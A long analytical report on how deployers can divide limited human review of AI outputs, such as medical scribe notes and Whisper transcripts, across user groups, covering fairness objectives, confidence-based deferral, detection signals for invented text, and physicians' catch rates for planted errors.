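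Review can also be nearly worthless however the deployer divides it. Shah and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that a second opinion has value only if it could change what someone does. When they made a false alarm five times as harmful as a missed finding, a radiologist's reading almost never changed the best decision. Reviewing 10% of the images then gained 0.0025 units of reward per image with targeting and 0.0007 without it, on a scale where a correct all-clear is worth 5 units. In a medical scribe's notes, an error that no clinician would ever act on does almost no harm, so it doesn't justify a review even if the reviewer is certain to find it.

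Uniform review has a further advantage, which is that it measures the error rate in every group. If every review goes to B, the deployer won't notice when the error rate in A rises. The best division for measurement differs from the best division for correction. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, use a classical result that the number of checks $n_g$ should follow a square root:

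$$n_g \propto \sqrt{\frac{w_g V_g}{c_g}}$$

Here $w_g$ is how much the deployer cares about precision for group $g$, $c_g$ is the cost of a check, and $V_g$ is the variance that remains after using the AI's prediction. For an error rate $e$, the variance is $e(1-e)$. If precision matters equally in both groups, A should get about 250 of the 1,000 reviews and B about 750.

Taking the square root reduces a tenfold difference to roughly a threefold one, so measurement gains less from departing from uniform checking. In a survey of 68 questions whose difficulty varied tenfold, the method by Ye and colleagues needed at most 4.5% fewer human answers than an equal division to reach the same precision. A deployer that mainly wants to correct errors can also keep some checks on A, since moving 100 of the 1,000 reviews from B to A leaves only 7.2 more errors in total.

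### Dividing attention when people check everything

A clinic whose doctors review and sign every note can still choose how long they spend on each. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) treat human effort as a budget that a planner can spread unevenly, because extra effort reduces errors more in some cases than in others. They tested the idea on detecting an eye disease caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5%, and an algorithm had a rate of 4%. Leaving the easier images to the algorithm and having more doctors look at each of the others reduced the rate to about 3.5%.

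To apply this to reading time, suppose that each extra second catches the same fraction of the errors that remain, and that a minute catches 80%. Spending a minute on each of the 10,000 outputs leaves 38 errors, as before. The division of time is best when one more second would catch as much in either group, and under this assumption that means

$$e_A\, e^{-t_A/\tau} = e_B\, e^{-t_B/\tau}$$

where $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the reading times and $\tau \approx 37$ seconds. The solution is 51 seconds for each output in group A and 137 seconds for each in group B. The total reading time doesn't change, but only 25 errors remain. The two sides of the equation are the residual error rates, so both groups end up at 0.25%. Taking nine seconds from each output in the larger group is enough to remove the disparity.

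The result depends on the assumption about reading time, which nobody has tested for AI scribes. If many of group B's errors are omissions that rereading cannot reveal, reviewers will catch fewer errors in the extra time and a gap will remain.

Reviewers can also divide their attention within a single output. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, split the assessment of about 3,400 conference papers into ten aspects, had a language model assess all of them, and used human judgments only for some. Under a simple linear model, people should assess the aspects that matter most to the final score and about which the AI's assessment leaves the most doubt. With 20–30% of the human input, the researchers predicted the papers' final scores about as well as with all of it. A doctor applies the same principle by reading the doses in a draft note more carefully than the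 small talk.

### How much a group label helps

Giving every review to group B requires the deployer to know who belongs to it, and it treats every output in the group as equally risky. How much this helps depends on the size of the group and of the disparity. If a group supplies a share $s$ of the outputs and has $\rho$ times the error rate of everyone else, its share of all errors is

$$\frac{s\rho}{s\rho + 1 - s}$$

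In the two-group example, $s$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 10, so reviewing 10% of the outputs covers 53% of the errors. The label is very useful here, although it misses almost half of the errors.

In the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues ran through Whisper, selecting segments by whether the speaker has aphasia is hardly better than selecting them at random. Reviewing every segment from speakers with aphasia would mean checking 41% of the material, and it would catch at most 92 of the 187 segments with invented text, or 49%. A random 41% would contain about 76 of them, so selecting by aphasia would catch at most about 16 more, or one for every 330 segments reviewed.

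Even this small advantage disappears if reviewers have to listen to the recordings. Segments from speakers with aphasia lasted 15.5 seconds on average, compared with 7.8 seconds for the control group, and made up 23 of the nearly 40 hours of audio. When staff hours are the limit and reviews differ in length, segments should be ranked by value per hour of review. An hour of audio contains 4.0 affected segments for the aphasia group and 5.6 for the control group, so reviewers who wanted to catch the most affected segments would start with the control group. They would start with the aphasia group if an invented sentence did more than 1.4 times as much harm to a speaker with aphasia as to a control speaker, which is plausible for someone who finds it hard to correct the record.

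A statistically significant difference between groups, like the one in the aphasia data, is therefore weak evidence that the group label is a good way to select outputs for review. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* makes the same point about genetic markers. The odds ratio is the odds of being affected for people with the marker, divided by the odds for people without it. A yes-or-no marker that flags 80% of affected people also flags 73% of unaffected people if the odds ratio is 1.5, 29% if it is 10, and 7% if it is 50. The odds ratio is about 1.4 for aphasia and 11 for group B.

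Features of the individual output may be a better basis for allocating review than the user's group. In the regression by Koenecke and colleagues, 20 additional words in a segment multiply the odds of invented text by about 3.1, more than twice the effect of aphasia. But a 30-word segment also takes about three times as long to check as a 10-word one, so most of the benefit per hour of review is again lost.

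Suppose a good individual score identifies 200 of B's outputs that contain 84 of its 100 errors, and 450 of A's that contain 54 of its 90. The other errors are spread evenly within each group. The deployer should then review all 650 of these outputs and use the remaining 350 reviews on other outputs from B. That leaves 74 errors, compared with 110 when it uses only the group label. Group A's error rate falls to 0.5%, but B's is 2.7% instead of 2% because A now gets some of B's reviews.

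In *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) also found in experiments that individual budgets tended to do better than group budgets. Their classifiers gathered more information about people who were harder to classify, for instance when judging whether a Mexican household was poor. The extra information came from additional data, not from human reviewers. Such a policy needs probabilities, and whether a model's own confidence scores can supply them is an empirical question.

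### Three objectives

So far the aim has been to prevent as much harm as possible, but a deployer may also care about how the remaining errors fall on different groups. Let $n_g$ be the number of outputs in group $g$ and $K$ the number of reviews available, so that $\sum_g n_g r_g \le K$. The residual error is again $R_g = e_g(1 - r_g d_g)$. Three possible objectives are:

$$\text{least total harm:} \quad \min \sum_g n_g h_g R_g$$

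$$\text{equal residual error:} \quad R_A = R_B$$

$$\text{lowest error for the worst-off group:} \quad \min \max_g R_g$$

Diana, Gill and colleagues study the last of these for training models in *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), but the formula applies equally to review. The table shows the results of following each objective in versions of the example where errors do equal harm and reviewers read each output at most once. Each cell gives the residual error in A and B, with the total number of errors in brackets. Where equality is impossible, the cell shows the result with the smallest possible gap.

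| Reviews and catch rate | Least total harm | Equal residual error | Lowest error for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000; 80% in both | 1% / 2% (110) | impossible; 1% / 2% (110) | 1% / 2% (110) |
| 1,000; 80% in A, 5% in B | 0.91% / 10% (182) | impossible; 1% / 9.5% (185) | 1% / 9.5% (185) |
| 1,000; 95% in both | 1% / 0.5% (95) | 0.99% / 0.99% (99.5) | 0.99% / 0.99% (99.5) |
| 5,000; 90% in both | 0.6% / 1% (64) | 1% / 1% (100) | at most 1% / 1% (64 to 100) |

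In the original example, giving every review to B is best under all three objectives, because B has the higher error rate both before and after review and a review there also catches more errors.

When reviewers catch only 5% of the errors in B, a review prevents more harm in A. A deployer minimising total harm would then give B no reviews, even though B's error rate is ten times A's. Prioritising the worst-off group instead leaves three more errors in total. A deployer can also compromise by minimising total error while keeping every group's error rate within a chosen limit, as Diana and colleagues propose for models. With a limit of 9.7%, B gets 600 reviews and A gets 400, which leaves 183.8 errors.

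With a catch rate of 95%, giving every review to B brings its error rate below A's, which makes A the worst-off group. Meeting either of the other two objectives then means moving 52 reviews back to A, which lowers A's rate by less than 0.01 percentage points and almost doubles B's. Helping the worst-off group means protecting the group with the highest error rate after review, which may not be the group with the highest rate before it.

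In the last row of the table, the deployer makes the groups equal by withholding review from A. After 1,000 reviews, B's error rate is 1%, the same as A's without any review. Using any of the remaining 4,000 reviews on A would make the groups unequal again. If the deployer insists on equality and reviews nothing twice, it has to leave them unused, and group A suffers 36 avoidable errors without any benefit to B. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down. Noriega-Campero and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that randomise some decisions for the better-served group, because the other group gains nothing, so no group would prefer the result.

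Minimising the highest error rate allows this waste but doesn't require it, because B's rate stays at 1% however the other 4,000 reviews are used. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) prevents the waste by minimising the error of the worst-off group first, then that of the next worst, and so on. In the example, the remaining reviews go to A, which leaves 64 errors.

Equalizing the error rates requires neglecting A here only because the deployer has run out of ways to help B. Suppose it can give some outputs a second reading, which catches 90% of the errors the first reader missed. If it uses 400 of the remaining reviews to reread outputs from B and 3,600 to read outputs from A, both groups have an error rate of 0.64%, again with 64 errors in total. A deployer should look for such options before it accepts worse service for one group to make the rates equal.

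A large system may have many groups, several limits and a review budget. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, show that even when the budget is the only limit, finding the best fixed rule can be computationally intractable if the rule must treat identical cases alike. The problem becomes much easier if the system may send a random share of identical cases to people.

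They also warn that a fair model and fair reviewers can still produce an unfair combination. For example, suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time and people are wrong 1% of the time, regardless of the group or which cases each is assigned. If people decide half of one group's cases and a tenth of the other's, the first group's error rate is 3% and the second's is 4.6%.

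## Tests of routing cases to people by model confidence

Many deployers don't know which user group an output belongs to, so they can't divide review by group. The usual alternative is to send human reviewers the outputs with low confidence scores, which researchers call selective classification. If low-scoring outputs are more likely to be wrong, users who get more errors also get more review.

This only works for a group if the scores separate right from wrong outputs within that group.

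### One threshold for everyone

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. Of all outputs with a confidence of 80%, about 80% should be correct. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ outputs into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and confidence:

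$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Confidence scores can be calibrated overall but badly wrong for a small group. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to 1,000 outputs. Of these, 900 come from group A, where 98% are right, and 100 come from group B, where 68% are right. In total, 950 are right, which matches the model's confidence. But if people review only outputs with confidence below 90%, they will review none of these, including the 32 wrong outputs from group B.

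Routing by confidence can reduce errors in both groups and still more than double the ratio between their error rates. In the earlier example with 10,000 outputs, group A had 90 errors in 9,000 outputs, group B had 100 errors in 1,000, and reviewers could check 1,000 outputs and caught 80% of the errors they saw. Suppose the 1,000 least confident outputs are 800 from A, containing 72 errors, and 200 from B, containing only 20 because the model is confident in its other 80 wrong outputs. Review then leaves 32.4 errors in A (0.36%) and 84 in B (8.4%), for a total of 116.4, compared with 174.8 after random review. Group B gets more than twice as much review per output as A, and its error rate is slightly lower than the 9.2% that random review leaves. But the ratio of B's error rate to A's rises from 10 to 23.

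*Beyond Global Metrics* (2025) describes this kind of hidden weakness in a real system that detects voice disorders. The detector was about 83% accurate, and recalibrating it on all speakers together greatly improved its average scores. But when the researchers split the speakers into six groups by age and gender, performance in many groups was close to random or worse. Calibrating each group separately still left some groups with poor results.

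Calibrated confidence scores don't necessarily distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. If a model gave every output in group B a confidence of 90%, and 90% of them were right, the scores would be perfectly calibrated for B but wouldn't help anyone choose which of B's outputs to check.

### Five datasets where the worst group gained least

The standard evidence on differences between groups comes from Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They chose five datasets in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the right answer. On chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube to drain it. A model may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid, and then fail on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose condition may still be undiagnosed.

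Jones and colleagues defined each group by its combination of correct answer and misleading feature. They then raised the confidence threshold and measured accuracy on the cases the model kept.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Worst group's accuracy as deferral rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photos | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Rises, then falls |
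| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Tube or other device | Rises, then falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five, so a deployer who looked only at the average would have concluded that deferral was working.

Deferring half of all cases on MultiNLI lowered the error rate from 35% to 25% in the worst group and from 23% to 5% in the next-worst. The gap between the two groups' error rates therefore grew from 12 points to 20, and the ratio from 1.5 to 5.

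These figures leave out the deferred cases. If the model deferred half of each group's cases (the actual shares differed between groups) and people decided all of them correctly, the error rate across all cases would be 12.5% in the worst group and 2.5% in the next-worst. Deferring a random half would leave 17.5% and 11.5%. Deferring by confidence therefore helps both groups more than random review does, but it sends people 89% of the errors in the next-worst group and only 64% in the worst. These percentages are the values of $r_g$ in the formula for residual error.

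The results on CelebA are worse. If a group's accuracy on the kept cases falls as deferral rises, the deferred cases include fewer of its errors than a random sample of the same size would, so random review would have been better for that group.

### Margins and borderline cases

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. For yes-or-no questions they define confidence as

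$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to its answer. A probability of 50% has a confidence of 0, and one of 88% has a confidence of 1. With a threshold of 1, the model defers every case with a margin between −1 and 1.

Suppose margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 1, 0.5 and −0.25.

| Group | Accuracy with no deferral | Share of cases kept | Accuracy on kept cases | Share of errors deferred |
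|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 84% | 52% | 96% | 86% |
| Middle | 69% | 38% | 82% | 78% |
| Least accurate | 40% | 33% | 32% | 62% |

Before deferral, the middle group's error rate is 1.9 times that of the most accurate group, and it rises to 4.1 times on the cases the model keeps. In the least accurate group, the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong than when it is right, so deferral removes right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

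Jones and colleagues prove that when margins follow any of a broad class of symmetric distributions, including the bell curve, raising the confidence threshold increases accuracy in groups that start above 50% and lowers it in groups that start below 50%. The worst group in CelebA starts below 50%. The worst groups in Waterbirds and the X-rays start above 50%, but their margins are lopsided, and the theory doesn't explain why their accuracy rises and then falls.

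Accuracy can also rise in every group while the disparity widens. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a group-agnostic reference, which keeps the same number of right answers and the same number of wrong answers as the model but picks each set at random from all the model's answers of that kind. The reference therefore keeps the same share of every group's errors, much like uniform review, and the ratio between two groups' odds of error stays constant. On MultiNLI that ratio would have stayed at 1.8 under the reference, but it rose to 6.3 with the actual confidence scores. On the other datasets, too, the worst group did substantially worse than it did under the reference.

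To match the reference, the worst group needs enough borderline cases, because the model defers those first. If both accuracies are above 50%, a necessary condition is

$$\frac{f_{\text{worst}}(0)}{f_{\text{others}}(0)} \ge \frac{e_{\text{worst}}}{e_{\text{others}}}$$

where $f(0)$ is the density of margins at zero and $e$ is the error rate. A group with three times the errors must have at least three times the density of borderline cases. In the bell-curve example, the middle group has 1.9 times the errors of the most accurate group but only 1.5 times the density, so it falls behind. The larger the disparity before deferral, the harder the condition is to meet.

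This suggests making the model equally accurate across groups before deferring any cases. Jones and colleagues did so with group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. The worst group's accuracy then rose consistently as more cases were deferred, at about the same pace as in the reference. Equal accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this, since two groups can have the same accuracy but different margin distributions, but in these experiments the distributions also became similar. The method needs group labels only during training, so the developer has to apply it.

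These datasets are hard cases, chosen because earlier models had relied on the misleading features. The models are also old, and an example's group depends on its correct answer, unlike groups defined by an accent or an impairment. The results show that a confidence threshold can widen a disparity, but not how often it does so in current products.

Disparities can look smaller across ordinary demographic groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tests models that predict whether a student will answer a maths question correctly. When the models deferred a fifth of all predictions, they deferred 19–22% for every gender. They deferred 15–18% for younger year groups and 22–29% for older ones, probably because older students get harder questions. But equal deferral isn't evidence of equal errors, as the two-group example shows.

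### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold also ignores how well people handle the cases that the model passes on. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer, which trains the whole system, including the person. It minimises

$$\sum_i \bigl[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i, m_i) + s_i\,\ell(y_i, d_i)\bigr]$$

where $y_i$ is the right answer, $m_i$ the model's answer, $d_i$ the person's, and $\ell$ the loss from a wrong answer. The system sets $s_i$ to 1 to defer a case. An ordinary reject rule has a fixed cost in place of the person's loss, and Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the person does equally well on every case.

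Their example is melanoma without pigment. A model that is bad at recognising it would normally defer such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the model should decide.

Madras and colleagues tested this on records of criminal defendants, to predict reoffending, and on health insurance data, to predict other illnesses. They simulated the decision-makers with a separate model that had extra information. In one test, they randomly reversed 30% of the simulated decision-maker's answers about younger defendants or male patients. As a result, the trained system deferred fewer of those cases and more of the others. The best combinations of model and decision-maker were more accurate than either alone, and the most accurate ones also had the highest accuracy for the worst-served subgroup.

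However, the simulation's conditions were more favorable than those a real deployer would face. For the defendants, the extra information was whether the person had later reoffended violently, which reveals the answer for those who had. A real deployer would also need a record of its reviewers' decisions on enough cases with known answers to learn where the reviewers fail.

Madras and colleagues tried to reduce disparities by penalizing differences between groups in false positives and false negatives. Later methods differ mainly in the information about groups they require.

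| Method | Group labels in training | Group label for each new case |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence threshold | No | No |
| Group DRO, then one threshold (Jones and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| Learning to defer with a fairness penalty (Madras and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, if each group has its own thresholds |
| Adjusting the scores after training (Charusaie and Samadi) | Yes | Yes, in the simplest form |
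| PecMan (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | No |

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) reviews a result by Schreuder and Chzhen on a benefit of deferral. A classifier that has to decide every case can't always have equal false-positive and false-negative rates across groups, but deferring some cases may make this possible. The paper also describes an algorithm by Yin and colleagues that learns to balance deferral across groups. Most such methods cover only broad groups, so disparities between smaller ones can remain.

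Charusaie and Samadi calculate the best routing rule for given limits on reviews and on the difference between groups. On data about defendants and incomes, their method kept to such limits better than the alternatives.

*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) introduces PecMan, a system with a separate model for each group, such as men and women, and another model that chooses for each image which of these to use and whether to involve a clinician. At 50% coverage on skin images, about 30% of the cases handled without a clinician went to the model for the other sex. This did little harm, because each model also worked adequately on the other group.

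On four collections of medical images, PecMan scored highest both for accuracy and on a measure that deducts points for differences between groups. But the second score rises with accuracy even if the disparity doesn't shrink. On chest X-rays grouped by race, PecMan scored 93.0 before the deduction and 92.2 after it. The version of fair learning to defer that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 91.0 and 90.8. PecMan scored higher but had more deducted than the older method, so it seems to have served both groups better while leaving a larger difference between them.

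Zhang and colleagues also simulated the clinicians, giving them accuracies between 92% and 98% and random errors. Random errors favour deferral, because a real clinician probably struggles with many of the same images as the model.

Deferral can also change how people decide. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that standard methods may send people a disproportionate share of cases from rare categories, and that this led to poorer decisions in a study with 226 participants. Models are also often unsure about groups with little training data, so decision-makers more often have to judge these groups' cases without a prediction. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that this can amplify disparities.

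### Confidence scores in speech recognition

Whisper computes two scores that could help select transcripts for review. The no-speech probability estimates how likely a segment is to contain no speech. The average log-probability summarizes the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced, and a value of −1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for each word or piece of a word.

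Whisper suppresses a segment only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1, as Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. So fluent invented text with a high log-probability gets through no matter how high the no-speech probability is. In their test on 26,963 clips of noise and other sounds, 86.9% passed the filter with Whisper large-v3 and 72.6% with the small model.

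In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 barely helped, reducing the share of non-speech clips with invented text from 47.2% to 46.0%. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* reports that the software that runs Whisper in production often lacks the model's built-in filters, so some deployers can't adjust the threshold at all.

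The scores also do poorly on real speech. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the two scores and a measure of repetition, using HALAS transcripts in which people had marked invented text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of inventions found with the share of flags that are correct, was 23.6%. Flagging every transcript would have given an F1 of about 38% at the dataset's overall invention rate of 23.8%. Part of the problem may be the classifier's cut-off. F1 depends on the cut-off and doesn't measure how well the scores rank transcripts by risk, and a deployer with a fixed number of reviews needs only the ranking.

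Commercial services have similar limits. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested nine recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, which a deployer couldn't know in advance, the recognisers' confidence scores flagged only 36% to 64% of the wrong words. Between 45% and 59% of the flagged words had been transcribed correctly. The average best threshold ranged from 0.55 for AssemblyAI to 0.94 for Google.

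Omitted words have no confidence score because they do not appear in the recogniser's output. Kuhn and colleagues excluded 7,489 omitted words from their analysis, nearly a fifth of all errors according to an estimate based on the services' average word error rates. A threshold on word scores cannot flag these omissions, and reviewers also tend to miss them.

The scores work better for choosing whole transcripts. The correlation between a transcript's average confidence and its word error rate (WER) ranged from −0.42 to −0.88, so transcripts with low confidence tended to contain more errors. This helps a clinic that has to decide which transcripts to check first. However, Kuhn and colleagues cite research suggesting that confidence scores become less reliable as accuracy falls, which would make them least reliable for the users who most need review.

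Severe background noise makes Whisper's confidence scores less reliable. Huo and colleagues found that the model's calibration held up fairly well until the noise was about three to ten times as powerful as the speech, although errors had begun to rise quickly before that. In heavier noise, 11.1% of the words and word pieces were wrong despite a confidence above 70%, excluding obvious hallucinations.

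Huo and colleagues then trained a small model to lower the confidence of suspicious words. The ECE fell from 0.086 to 0.036, but the scores became hardly better at separating right words from wrong ones. At the threshold where the rate of accepting wrong words equals the rate of rejecting right ones, that rate fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) reports a similar result. On recorded conversations, one trained estimator cut the ECE from 13.6% to 3.5%, but the AUC, the chance that a right word or word piece scores higher than a wrong one, rose only from 78.4% to 79.3%. Calibration gains like these help a deployer estimate how many errors it is letting through, but they won't help it find many more errors with the same number of reviews.

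### Confidence by accent, impairment and language

No one seems to have published a measurement of how well a speech recogniser's confidence scores work for different accents. For speech impairments there is some indirect evidence. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2025) used confidence scores to guide a language model that corrects transcripts. Low confidence was a useful sign of fixable errors in both groups of speakers. When people with Parkinson's disease read set texts, the corrections improved 64% of the utterances with below-average confidence and 18% of the others. For speakers who had dysarthria from causes such as cerebral palsy or ALS, the figures were 9.6% and 2.4%.

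But confidence scores weren't comparable across collections. In a set of personal commands and spontaneous speech from people with Parkinson's, the word error rate was 9.9%, and utterances with below-average confidence had an average score of 0.926. In the dysarthria recordings, the error rate was slightly higher, at 10.8%, but the average score for such utterances was also higher, at 0.954. A threshold of 0.94 would therefore flag a typical low-confidence utterance in the Parkinson's recordings but miss one in the dysarthria recordings. The diagnosis may not be the cause, because the texts and recording conditions also differed. The study also included no unimpaired speakers for comparison.

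When the language model corrected all of the dysarthria transcripts, regardless of confidence, the word error rate rose from 10.8% to 20.0%. When it corrected only those containing a low-confidence word, the rate was almost unchanged at 10.7%.

Researchers have compared chatbots' confidence across languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) put the same exam questions to models in several languages and counted wrong answers expressed with strong certainty. GPT-4o's rate was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. *MSQA* (2026) asked newer models questions about particular cultures in those cultures' own languages. For most of the models, only 20% to 50% of the answers given with a reported confidence above 90% were right. A deployer that let these answers through without human review would pass on at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Even GPT-5.2,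 the best calibrated model, had an expected calibration error of 34%.

### Signals from the recording or a second transcript

A deployer can use signals other than the model's confidence. Jasiński and colleagues tested several for detecting invented text in Whisper's transcripts. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a transcript with invented text gets a higher risk score than one without, so an AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

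| Signal | What it requires | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's internal states while writing | Access to the model's internals | 85–88% |
| Characters written per second | Transcript and length of the recording | 68% |
| Improbable wording | Transcript and a language model | 66% |
| Poor fit between text and sound | Transcript and recording | 61% |
| Known stock phrases | Transcript | 54% |
| Repeated phrases | Transcript | 50% |

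The internal states are by far the best signal, but a clinic that buys a finished scribe usually has no access to them. Jasiński and colleagues also used a classifier and a language model given the correct transcript, but the three methods together still missed 12% of the inventions. Nearly all of these were single words such as "was" or "the", which seldom matter. None of these results are broken down by user group.

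The share of silence in a recording is easy to measure, and Barański and colleagues found that long stretches without speech make Whisper more likely to invent text. But in the recordings from Koenecke and colleagues, choosing silent segments for human review would mostly pick out speakers with aphasia, and within that group silence barely distinguished the segments with invented text. Among the older adults whom Cohn and colleagues recorded, those with dementia had more errors but fewer pauses, so selecting by silence would have favored the speakers with fewer errors.

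Disagreement between transcripts is a more direct sign of error. Koenecke and colleagues found their 187 segments by running the transcription twice and comparing the results, which shows that repetition can reduce thousands of segments to a manageable number. People checked only the flagged segments, so this doesn't show that the method works equally well for both groups.

Comparing two recognisers should catch many inventions that one recogniser repeats across two runs, but the second system adds false alarms. In the HALAS data, Whisper large-v3 invented text in 23.8% of clips, and the system with the fewest inventions did so in 21.4%. If the two fail independently, at least one of them invents text in 40% of clips, so reviewers would have to check at least that many to find Whisper's 23.8%. Two recognisers trained on similar speech may also mishear an unfamiliar accent as the same wrong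 word, and the comparison would then miss errors affecting the users it was meant to protect.

These signals could be tested by accent with existing data. The HALAS clips come from *Earnings-22* (2022), a collection of company earnings calls that covers seven regional accents, and people have already marked the invented text in transcripts from seven speech recognisers. If the clips were spread evenly, each accent would have about 120 Whisper transcripts with invented text. That is enough to compare two accents and detect a difference of about 17 percentage points in the share of inventions that a signal catches, but not enough to detect a small difference.

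## Experiments with human reviewers

The number of errors that human review removes depends on the reviewers' catch rate as well as on which outputs are routed to them. Most of the examples so far assumed a catch rate of 80% in every group, but an experiment with physicians suggests a much lower rate for AI-drafted text. Other experiments show that people's accuracy can change with the user group, the mix of cases and the information on the screen.

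### Catch rates for planted errors

The direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant known errors in AI drafts and count how many the reviewers correct. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each physician edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them, and that four of the replies contained errors.

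According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without any edits, so between four and eight physicians per error edited the draft without properly fixing the error. The amount of editing is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a reviewer catches.

A catch rate this low would remove most of the benefit of reviewing everything. In the clinic example, if reviewers caught 30% of errors instead of 80%, full review would leave 8.4% of notes wrong for patients with long pauses and 2.8% for everyone else. The gap between the groups would be 5.6 percentage points instead of 1.6.

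The study is small, so a 30% catch rate among 20 physicians could be off by about 20 points either way for any single error. The rate also depends on the error: five of six physicians corrected the emergency department draft that mentioned a splint nobody had applied. The messages came from a simulation, so the physicians who reviewed them couldn't draw on their memory of the patient, as a doctor who reads a note after a visit can.

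The earlier examples may overstate how much harder omissions are to catch than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, reports that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. There were only four errors in total, so this is weak evidence that the two kinds are equally hard to catch. But the physicians missed most errors of both kinds, which counts against the idea that reviewers catch invented details and miss only what is absent.

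The companion paper tested language models as reviewers of notes written by other models, and found them much worse at noticing missing facts than at checking the facts present. Five kinds of remedy, including new prompts and repeated votes, failed to make them reliable on single notes. A deployer that adds such a reviewer will probably get little help with omissions, the most common error in most audits of scribes.

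Fox and colleagues also describe a vendor's comparison of 385 consultations in which a calibrated automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without it flagged errors in 6.2%. If all the automated flags were right, the clinicians found errors in about a quarter as many notes. But many of those flags may have been trivial or wrong, and the vendor deliberately chose two methods with different sensitivity, so the clinicians' true catch rate could be much higher.

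Evaluations in real clinics usually can't measure what share of errors reviewers catch, because the reviewers are the only people who look for errors. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated their own notes. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relied on clinicians to audit themselves. Such studies don't count errors that the physician overlooked, so a low error count could mean either that the scribe was accurate or that the physician missed its mistakes.

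Reviewers also differ from one another. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which pairs of raters scored 220 emergency department notes for quality, and their scores correlated at only 0.07. A catch rate from one group of doctors may be a poor estimate for another, although the study measured note quality rather than errors.

### Why invented text gets through

A reader can find some errors from the text alone, when the text contradicts itself or makes no sense. Invented text often has neither problem, because a language model produces likely wording, which tends to fit the surrounding sentences. *For the record* notes that AI drafts can read fluently while containing errors serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

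*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gives an example from simulated health records. An AI summary stated that a clinician had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the disease was getting worse. The full record showed that the clinician had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test. The rater could spot the invented reason only because they had the record, since worsening disease is the usual reason for an increase and nothing in the summary contradicted it.

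For a transcript, the audio is the equivalent of the record. A reader would probably question Whisper's "Thank you for watching!" in a medical interview. But its invented text about softened butter fit with the speaker's previous mention of bread and peanut butter, and a reviewer without the recording couldn't catch such an error by reading more carefully.

The doctor who signs a scribe's note is in a better position because they were in the room. But memory is a weaker check than a recording, and *From authoring to editing* argues that reviewing a fluent draft, unlike writing a note, invites quick acceptance. A reviewer only has to find nothing wrong, without recalling and arranging the facts as a writer must. Memory also doesn't help when the doctor never had the right information, as with the Spanish-speaking patients whose interpreters made mistakes.

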